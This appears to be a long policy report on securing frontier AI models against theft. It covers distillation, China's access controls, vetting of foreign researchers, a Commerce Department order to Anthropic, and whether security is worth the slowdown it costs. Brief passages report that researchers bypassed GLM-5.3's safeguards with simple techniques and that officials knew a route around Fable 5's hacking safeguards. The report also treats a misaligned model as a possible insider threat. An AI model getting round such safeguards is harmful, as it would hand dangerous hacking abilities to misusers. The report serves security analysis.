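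The open-closed gap also hints at how much a rival would gain from stealing insights. Chinese developers stay within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips. Either their methods are already about as good, which leaves less to steal than Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, or they rely heavily on distillation. If they rely on distillation, blocking it would widen the gap and make both weights and insights more valuable to a spy.

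### How the camps read the gap

To a hawk, a short lead makes each month more valuable. If the United States is three months ahead, losing three months means losing the whole lead, and the next advance may come from China. But a sceptic can use the same number to argue that there is little left to steal. Who is right depends on how the lead brings benefits. If they build up gradually, through sales or slightly better military software, a theft would lose the United States about three months of them. If the first country to automate AI research pulls away for good, as Aschenbrenner expected, even three months could decide the contest, and the loss would be much larger.

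Hawks who measure China's gain from a theft by the gap between open and closed models may overstate it. China's government may be able to use its companies' unreleased models, so its gain would be the difference between the stolen model and the best one inside China.

Safety advocates who fear misuse care less about the number of months than about whether the stolen model can do something dangerous that open models can't. For hacking, that has changed within a year. Selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A thief with a copy in April could have exploited such flaws while the defenders were still looking for them. GLM-5.3 has since given everyone some of that ability, and Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Stealing Mythos Preview now would therefore add much less danger than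 stealing it in the spring would have.

Safety advocates who want to preserve time for alignment work are closer to the hawks, because they also care about the size of the lead, regardless of the model's capabilities.

### China's own debate

Chinese officials have also been discussing how to protect their country's models. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three people familiar with the talks, the commerce ministry led meetings in June and early July with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The limits discussed covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting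 who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. They hadn't settled the scope of the rules, which might cover only future models.

Legal experts had already suggested one possible design at a roundtable in May, which a journal of China's Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or off the public internet. This resembles the tiered secrecy that Jason Ross Arnold proposed for the United States. Fear of American AI was one motive. Two of the sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

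Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing, but he also called for security and controllability. Some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees because Xi made both points, and thinks Beijing wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them. It fits that reading that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August before releasing the weights. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November shows that Chinese companies could still publish their best work.

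If Beijing kept the strongest models at home, the objection that theft hardly matters would be much less convincing outside China. Criminals and smaller states would have only weaker models to download, unless American companies such as Amazon filled the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure. Chinese officials would gain nothing new from the change, because they could still use the models they kept at home.

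### Measuring what a theft would add

The biggest unknown is how far private models are ahead of public ones. For each model they release, developers could tell CAISI when an internal model first passed its score, and CAISI could publish the typical delay before release without naming companies. Adding that delay to the gap between open and closed models would give a fair estimate of how long a thief's advantage lasts.

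CAISI and UK AISI could also measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones on dangerous tasks, which is what safety advocates most want to know. The two have already worked together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Using private tests and long tasks, they could record when a closed model without its safeguards first succeeded at each dangerous task and when an open-weight model did. If open models usually followed within two or three months, there would be little reason to pay for the costliest protection against misuse of stolen weights. A gap of a year on even one such task, such as designing a new pathogen, would justify heavy spending.

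A developer could test how much a rival can gain through distillation by having one of its own teams copy the company's model through ordinary customer accounts, using about as many tokens as the American agencies say Chinese companies took. The team would then compare the copy with the original skill by skill. A rival could get the skills that failed to transfer only by stealing the weights.

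## Whether to vet or exclude foreign-national researchers

A rival can get an AI lab's secrets without breaking in if an employee copies a file or passes on a training recipe. Many researchers at American labs come from other countries, including China. People who agree that the labs need better security disagree about whether to exclude researchers by nationality or vet each one, with stricter checks for those with more access. Universities, Asian American groups and some people in the industry distrust both policies because they expect them to drive talent away.

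### Keeping Chinese nationals out

On January 13, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the 17 U.S. national laboratories. The laboratories supply much of the expertise for the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to use AI for science. In the letter, published by Cotton's office as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), the senators said the Energy Department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting U.S. permanent residents, for access to laboratory sites, information or technology in fiscal 2024.

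The senators argued that vetting wouldn't be enough. More Chinese nationals arrive than the department's counterintelligence office can check. China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so a check will often find nothing. And the Chinese state can press scientists to hand over what they have learned even if they have no such links.

Cotton and Mike Lee of Utah returned to this last point in a second letter, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) released on June 23. They cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they read as obliging every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. They also wrote that in fiscal 2025 the laboratories had about 1,900 Chinese nationals on short visits, 1,300 on long research assignments and 2,100 in formal employment.

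Cotton and Lee introduced the GATE Act, a bill to restrict access, in March 2025. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes a House version that Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina led in August 2026. The House bill would exclude nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and cancel approvals they already hold. The energy secretary could still admit someone whose work was worth the risk, after consulting counterintelligence officials, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. The bill would therefore change the default from admission to exclusion while still allowing judgments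 about individuals.

The bill concerns the government's own laboratories, but some people in the technology industry want AI companies to favour citizens too. In October 2026 Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, argued on X that the industry should focus on hiring Americans. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that covers both episodes.

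### Questions for nine companies

On April 29, 2026, two other Republican senators, Jim Banks and Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, wrote directly to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, as the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Each letter contained the same nine questions, with answers due May 20, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. The senators asked how each company vets staff and watches for insider threats, how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those have "direct or indirect privileged access to weights", and how that number has changed.

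The question about access is more useful than a headcount. A company with 400 Chinese employees, two of whom can reach the weights, has a much smaller problem than one with 40 who all can. But the public still doesn't know which situation each company is in. The committee published the letters without replies, and in July, seven weeks after the deadline, company-level figures on foreign talent were still not public, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel.

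### The June order to Anthropic

For two weeks in June 2026, the government excluded foreign staff from a frontier developer's best models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

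On June 26 Lutnick dropped the requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organisations on an approved list and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. This applied only to Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the order until June 30, when he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

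The stated reason was misuse, not the theft of weights. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from using the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic answered that the method worked in only one narrow case and that other companies' public models had the same weakness.

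Locking out Anthropic's engineers did not address that weakness. The lockout looks like a side effect of using export law, because its licence requirements also cover foreigners working inside the United States. Lutnick's first concession included the staff, which fits this reading.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence to ship chips to a particular buyer, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

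Other labs had reason to worry. Khawam and Schnabel, citing the news site The Information, write that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June. The newsletter The State of AI reports that after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully on the issue. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* concluded that applying the restriction to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them.

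In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what it would do to keep access open for foreign employees "determined not to present a national security risk". This wording assumes that someone has vetted those employees.

### Vetting by access

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. If a company in California lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read a controlled chip design, the law treats that as sending the design to China. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under these rules.

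Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked with this rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled information and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want every frontier lab with foreign staff who might access controlled information to have such a plan. Other companies log who opened which file, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information without anyone opening a file, so Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the plans by having labs log staff prompts and model outputs.

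One screening proposal borrows from the rules on arms exports. Under one provision, nationality alone doesn't disqualify someone from seeing weapons data. The employer may instead check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass on information. The employer checks more closely when the person could do more damage.

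| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no need for controlled information | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking skills | A review of substantive contacts |
| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Criteria adapted from government security clearances, a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

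The SL5 Standard also scales vetting and monitoring to a person's access. The strictest checks would apply to very few people if a lab also limited access as RAND suggests for SL3, where at most 20 people may copy the weights. This partly answers Cotton's objection about numbers, because an office that can't investigate thousands of visitors to the national laboratories might manage 20 people at each of nine companies.

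Nationality still matters when labs vet researchers. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer must apply for a licence for each Chinese national and keep that person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. The government's policy is to refuse applications involving weapons data covered by the arms rules. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests designed to elicit weapons information, though not away from the models in general.

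The deemed-export rule also protects model weights less than it seems to. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have controlled them, but the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown. With the June order gone as well, export law applies to a lab mainly through what its models can produce. If a company wants its control plan to protect the weights themselves, it has to choose to include them.

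### The California obstacle

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. Under state law, an employer who pays an outside firm to investigate a job applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

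A presidential memorandum in June told federal agencies to help companies with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that these agencies could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for all other jobs.

Either solution has a drawback that the article doesn't discuss. People get a copy of their report so they can correct it. Without a copy, an engineer could lose a career and never learn that an agency had confused two people with the same name or mistaken an old university post for a current one. Government employees who are refused a clearance normally get written reasons and a chance to appeal. A system for private labs would need something similar, perhaps a reviewer with a clearance who can see the evidence and hear the engineer's side.

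### What exclusion would cost

Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure shows how much the field owes to immigration, but it overstates how many people a ban would remove because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. A ban on Chinese nationals alone would affect a much smaller group, whose size nobody has published.

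Researchers who have already come from China tend to stay. Of about 100 Chinese AI scholars who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 87 percent were still in the United States in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment figures in the Marine Corps Times. Fewer now leave China in the first place. The Economist counted where NeurIPS authors educated in China were working, and the share still in China rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. (Khawam and Schnabel cite another tracker to say that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's count.)

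China's best students increasingly stay at home regardless of US policy, so a ban would deter fewer newcomers than it would have in 2019. The larger loss would be the experienced researchers already in American labs. Kahn reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China.

China hawks should worry more than most about researchers returning to China. They take years of know-how with them, and a new employer there can use much of it without anyone copying a document. Researchers have left the US national laboratories for China even without a ban. According to MeriTalk, a private intelligence report counted 162 Chinese nationals who moved to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos, or about five a year. An AI lab that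 dismissed all its Chinese staff at once could send people home much faster.

In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign researchers a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them. She said only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. Citizenship would end the deemed-export problem, since the rule doesn't apply to citizens, and would give people a stronger stake in the country. It wouldn't stop the Chinese security services from pressuring researchers through their parents in China.

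### The China Initiative

Critics of both exclusion and vetting cite the Justice Department's China Initiative, which sought to find economic spies from 2018 to 2022, as a warning. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all of the charges, according to the Marine Corps Times. About 30 percent of the programme's 77 cases accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding. In many of those cases, the rules hadn't required disclosure, or the partners and funding didn't exist. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He is American, so a rule against Chinese nationals would not have applied to him.

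Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the programme's errors on investigators who treated co-authorship, affiliation or nationality as signs of a security risk and mistook old ties for current ones. He fears that automated tools will repeat these mistakes. The Pentagon is turning to software after an inspector general found two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. A House committee report that relied partly on AI had already named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one.

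Smith's criticism applies most directly to exclusion, which uses nationality as its only proxy. But a check for substantive contacts can go wrong in the same way. Almost everyone who grew up in China stays in contact with Chinese nationals, including family, and many travel there regularly. If reviewers count a weekly call to a parent as a warning sign, graduated vetting has much the same effect as exclusion and requires more paperwork. If they ignore such calls, they may miss family ties that the Chinese state could use to apply pressure.

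Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, objects to the secrecy of the new tools. The Pentagon hasn't told researchers what data it will collect or how it will weigh it, and she fears ethnic profiling. She wants the United States to encourage AI researchers to come, raise families and stay. Her complaint is mainly about how officials vet people, and Smith also accepts that some research carries security risks. Few people who have spoken publicly about the labs appear to oppose all vetting.

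### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a small circuit board and microphone behind a television in a conference room that executives used. They say OpenAI's security staff found the device before he came back for it. He is charged with unlawfully intercepting communications, and his lawyer says he will fight the charge.

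The FBI was also considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. Investigators wanted to know whether Alfozan, without being recruited, had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government. Prosecutors say he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to hire him for an AI project.

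People on both sides of the hiring debate cited the case, but it is a poor argument for exclusion. Saudi Arabia isn't among the five countries in the GATE Act, and Grassley and Banks had asked only about Chinese nationals. Alfozan is also a permanent resident, so he isn't a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. Keeping him out would have required hiring only citizens, as Luckey and Maguire prefer.

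Vetting might have done better, though only if OpenAI had looked beyond America's adversaries and kept looking after it hired Alfozan. The alleged messages date from 2025 and 2026. In a podcast interview that a reviewer could have heard the month before his arrest, he said he belonged to a group of Saudi technology workers in Silicon Valley that advised Saudi organisations. That work was legal and he mentioned it openly, so on its own it would have justified talking to him but not dismissing him. In the end a search of the room found the device, whoever had put it there.

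### Pressure from Beijing

Vetting is weakest against the senators' third argument, that the state can put pressure on someone who has done nothing wrong. Cotton is right that better files won't solve this, because a background check covers only a researcher's past and the pressure may begin later, for example when an official visits the family.

The legal part of his argument is less convincing than the practical part. China's intelligence law tells citizens to cooperate, but it gives Beijing no way to punish a refusal in California. Beijing can, however, put pressure on people through their relatives, property and future visas, and it can do this to a naturalised American or a green-card holder as easily as to a Chinese citizen. A rule based on citizenship therefore misses many of the people whom China could pressure. It also treats a rare outcome as certain. The January letter said that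 Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", and nobody has produced evidence for anything close to that.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a company employs 500 Chinese nationals, one of whom will steal for the state. A ban would stop the thief but also remove 499 honest people. Screening that catches 80 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest employees would probably stop the thief and would restrict about 25 honest people. If China hides its agents so well that screening catches only 20 percent of them, the company would still restrict about 25 honest people but would probably miss the thief.

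The balance also depends on what the company is protecting. If only 20 people can copy the weights and two of them are Chinese nationals, moving both to other work would disrupt little, and a careful company might do it without a law. It could also prevent anyone, of any nationality, from copying the file alone. A company can't restrict algorithmic insights this way, because hundreds of researchers need some of them every day. Exclusion would disrupt the most work there, and vetting would have to cover the most people. The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, involved documents containing this kind of information.

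### Where safety advocates stand

Few safety advocates have taken a public position on whether labs should employ Chinese nationals. Their proposals about insiders mostly do not distinguish by nationality. RAND's SL3 background checks apply to every employee, and Anthropic's policy covers even its chief executive. The SL5 Standard also counts a misaligned model as an insider, and no hiring rule could exclude one.

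This favors vetting people according to their access and applying the same rules to everyone. Such rules suit people who worry about thieves of any nationality and about a lab's own leaders. Excluding foreign nationals could also deprive the field of some alignment researchers. Safety advocates who hope for an agreement with China might value the personal contacts that exclusion would break.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the June order "simply cartoonish", but speculated that people who fear extinction from AI, perhaps including some of Anthropic's staff, might welcome it because it would slow development. However, the order would mainly slow American labs, and would send some of their researchers to Chinese ones.

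### A test for vetting

Cotton and the supporters of vetting disagree mainly about how often a check finds the people it should, which the government could measure. Counterintelligence officials hold files on people convicted of stealing technology for foreign states. They could give independent reviewers what an employer could have known about each person a year before the theft, mixed with the files of ordinary employees, and ask which people the reviewers would have restricted. If the reviewers picked out most of the thieves and few of the others, the case for a ban would be weak. If they did little better than chance, Cotton would be right that vetting offers false comfort, and labs would have to rely on limiting access. The test would somewhat overstate how well vetting works because it would leave out thieves who were never caught.

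The companies could answer Grassley and Banks's question about access and let the committee publish the totals without names. The totals would show whether a nationality rule for people with access to weights would affect a dozen people or a thousand. Companies also know how many foreign researchers resigned or turned down offers after June 12, compared with the same months of 2025. A sharp rise, especially among people who then went to China, would support Marcus's warning. If hardly anyone left, officials would have less reason to fear an exodus the next time they consider a ban.

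## How much speed each camp would give up for security

Isolation, vetting and secrecy all slow research, which reduces a country's lead. Hawks and safety advocates both want to protect that lead, but many safety advocates want to use it to develop AI more slowly and carefully, while many hawks want to extend it.

### What a lead is for

When the question of slowing AI development over safety fears came up in September 2026, President Trump pointed to China and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) explains the reasoning by drawing on Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more. Brose thinks AI is different because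 better AI helps to build the next generation, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. He wants as much care as possible but says "we cannot slow down".

Other hawks want to widen the American lead. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months and discusses how to pull further ahead. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly to "maintain and extend" the lead. But Chhabra's main way to do this was to keep advanced chips from China, which lengthens the lead without requiring American labs to work faster.

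The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, is at the other extreme. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Safety advocates who expect less cooperation treat a lead as time that can be given up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) plans for a leader that can give up one to 12 months. It also covers a government that would regulate AI companies as much as it could without losing to China. The plan doesn't guarantee a high degree of safety, and it assumes that the leader will be inclined to keep going.

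Dario Amodei combines the two positions. In his September essay, he argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from models that weak. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he rejected a pause but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He would slow down only as much as possible without letting China catch up.

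In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that that limit is looser than it looks. On Parrack's figures, the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with some of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that rushing can also slow a lab down, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

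Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the idea of a lead measured in months. He asks which capabilities it covers, and how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Someone who shares these doubts will expect both theft and delay to do less harm.

### How security slows research

The simplest way to protect a secret is to tell fewer people. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to its most important recent secrets. In the scenario, a lockdown cuts that to 200 and then to about 100. Dean starts from a guess that 0.5 percent of such employees are compromised, roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. If that rate applied to each person independently, at least one spy would be almost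 certain among 2,000 people. The chance would be 63 percent among 200 and 39 percent among 100. But the lockdown also means that 1,900 people can no longer build on the newest results. The company in the scenario can tolerate this because AI does much of their work, which a lab can't yet count on.

Isolated networks cut researchers off from the internet and outside software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that developers could build today, with proven technology, to run finished models. The sites' fixed software and limited connections restrict them mostly to national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is tolerable for answering queries, but it would hinder researchers, who change their code every day.

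Reviews slow work down. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted several people to sign off before any code runs. A participant in a forum debate described a milder rule, under which a second, randomly chosen person inspects every command that uses the weights in an unusual way. If such a review doubled the time a task takes, a team that needed it for 10 percent of its work would complete about 9 percent less in a year. A team that needed it for 40 percent, as an interpretability team might, would complete about 29 percent less.

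A fixed waiting period takes up a larger share of a project's time as research gets faster. RAND's 24-hour wait for changes to the code around the weights barely affects a month-long project, but it doubles the length of the same project if an AI system can finish it in a day. AI reviewers could shorten other checks, but a lab that fears misaligned models would hesitate to let one model approve another's code.

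Vetting also slows hiring. If a lab grows by 50 percent a year and each recruit waits six months for clearance, it has about 18 percent fewer cleared staff than it would without the wait. Recruits can work on less sensitive projects while they wait, so output would fall by less than 18 percent.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much security slows AI research. RAND's experts disagreed about the harm to productivity, and Jeffrey Ladish's guess of a third of the budget for SL5 concerned money. The 10 percent figure is an illustration Aschenbrenner used in *Situational Awareness*. Dean forecasts that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months even as a top government priority, but research could continue while the defences were being built.

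The slowdown surely grows with the security level. One forum participant who favours SL5 expects it to be a large burden, especially if a lab has to introduce it in a hurry.

By Parrack's figures, 3.5 times the chips gives 1.9 times the speed, which suggests that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. A lab that loses 10 percent of its speed would then need about 23 percent more chips to recover it. This works only if chips can make up for lost staff time, which is doubtful when the delay comes from a person waiting for approval.

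### A break-even example

If security slows research by 10 percent for a year, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, security is worth the delay when it lowers the chance of theft by at least 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points. With a three-month lead, the threshold rises to 40 points.

The table shows the reduction in the chance of theft that would justify other slowdowns and leads.

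| Slowdown for a year | Progress lost | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 months | 20 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| 10 percent | 1.2 months | 40 points | 20 points | 13 points |
| 30 percent | 3.6 months | Never pays | 60 points | 40 points |

The value of a security measure depends on how much it reduces the risk of theft, and that reduction can be small even when the risk is large. Harjas cites a July break-in at OpenAI, in which the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts, as a sign that state hackers would easily succeed. If so, the chance of theft without better security could be close to 100 percent. But a measure that stops start-ups and criminals may barely hinder a state, and it would then fail the test. If the chance of theft is only 15 percent, protecting a six-month lead cannot justify a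 measure that delays a lab by 1.2 months.

The same arithmetic counts against stopping research until the labs are secure, as Harjas's argument implies they should. If security takes 12 months to build, a complete halt loses 12 months of progress, while a theft that was certain to happen would lose only the six-month lead. A halt therefore makes sense only if something besides that lead is at stake. Harjas fears the theft of a superhuman automated researcher, which could be worth far more than six months of lead. A halt would also lose less than 12 months of lead if Chinese labs depend on American models to advance, as American agencies claim.

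The tradeoff is different for a single company than for the country, because if one company alone accepts the 10 percent slowdown, its American rivals gain 1.2 months on it. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons and wanted every lab to accept the friction of tighter security. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" culture is incompatible with the security superintelligence would need. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially.

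### How each camp would change the sum

Safety advocates would also count the harm a thief could do with the model. If they think this harm is as bad as losing six more months of lead, a theft is equivalent to losing 12 months, and the threshold falls from 20 points to 10. Some would also welcome slower work. If they welcome half of the 1.2-month delay, the threshold falls to 5 points, and someone who wants the whole delay would accept security even if theft were unlikely.

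Strict security controls slow alignment research as well, sometimes more than other work. The delay helps only if it slows the development of dangerous capabilities more than it slows the research meant to make them safe.

Hawks would also count the risk that China overtakes the United States. Suppose they consider this as bad as losing 24 months, and think the slowdown from security makes it 5 points more likely. The loss from the slowdown then doubles from 1.2 months to 2.4, which would raise the threshold to 40 points. But a theft also increases the risk of being overtaken. If it adds 25 points, the loss from a theft rises from six months to 12, and the threshold returns to 20 points.

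Brose's fear of an unrecoverable loss therefore doesn't by itself count against security. With a six-month lead, that fear raises the threshold only if the slowdown adds more than a fifth as much risk of being overtaken as a theft would. A hawk who thinks 1.2 months could decide the contest should resist strict controls, but one who thinks China would need a stolen model to pull ahead should accept them, even if they slow development considerably.

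### Security and the pressure to race

Secure weights make it easier for a leader to slow down, because it no longer has to plan for a rival with a copy of its model. Parrack adds that slowing down would give the labs time to improve their security. Even with good security, the leader still needs a way to find out how fast the rival is progressing on its own.

But a lead is more valuable when others can't steal it, so some safety advocates worry that security encourages racing. By Brose's reasoning, a leader with secure weights should go faster, while Amodei would use the same position to slow down. Weight security alone doesn't determine which of them a president or chief executive will follow.

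China might also react badly. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. China has already called the American companies' proposals to slow down a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). If China could no longer copy American models, its government might put more money into Chinese ones, though a chip shortage would limit its progress.

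Sabotage doesn't require as many chips. A state that fears losing for good could corrupt a rival's training data or damage its data centres without stealing anything. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. A lead is most likely to provoke sabotage when the other side believes it will be decisive. A lead of a few months that other models will soon erase gives China much less reason to take the risk. A secure lead is therefore more likely to calm a race if the leading state can show that it doesn't intend to use it for domination, which is hard to do credibly while officials talk about winning.

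### What would settle the question

A developer could measure how much new security controls slow research by moving teams to them at different times, in random order, and comparing how long each team takes to get from an approved idea to a result. Teams of AI agents would make this easier, because their logs already record each step. The developer could publish the percentage slowdown without describing the controls. Test attacks by the NSA before and after the change would give a rough idea of how much the chance of theft had fallen. With those two numbers and an estimate of the lead, anyone could replace the invented figures in the break-even example.

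The dispute over what a lead is for is partly about values, but safety advocates also predict that developers will use extra time for safety. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators access similar to what a company's employees have. The evaluators could report what share of the company's computing power goes to safety research, and whether that share rises when its lead grows. If it doesn't, a longer lead is much less useful to safety advocates.

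Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) suggests a way to act before the camps agree. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would justify a slowdown, and hold off until those appear. Hawks who oppose slowing down today could accept this condition, and safety advocates could use the time before it is met to get the slowest parts of SL5 built.

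## What developers have paid for security

Building the slowest parts of SL5 early means paying for protection before a law or a theft forces developers to. American developers have promised little of this, and Anthropic has withdrawn part of what it promised. But Anthropic has also made sacrifices for security that its own policy didn't require. The best documented is a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run.

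### What each company has promised

The table lists five developers' security promises and the date of the framework containing each. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Developer and framework | Security promised | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Already in force; no date for anything higher |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Controls that reduce the risk enough, with no named level | Before it deploys a High model, and during development of a Critical one |
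| Google, April 2026 | Security Level 2+ for models that criminals could misuse | When a model reaches the threshold, unless other developers protect similar models less |
| Meta, February 2025 | Protection against hacking and exfiltration, with no named level | When a model reaches High risk |
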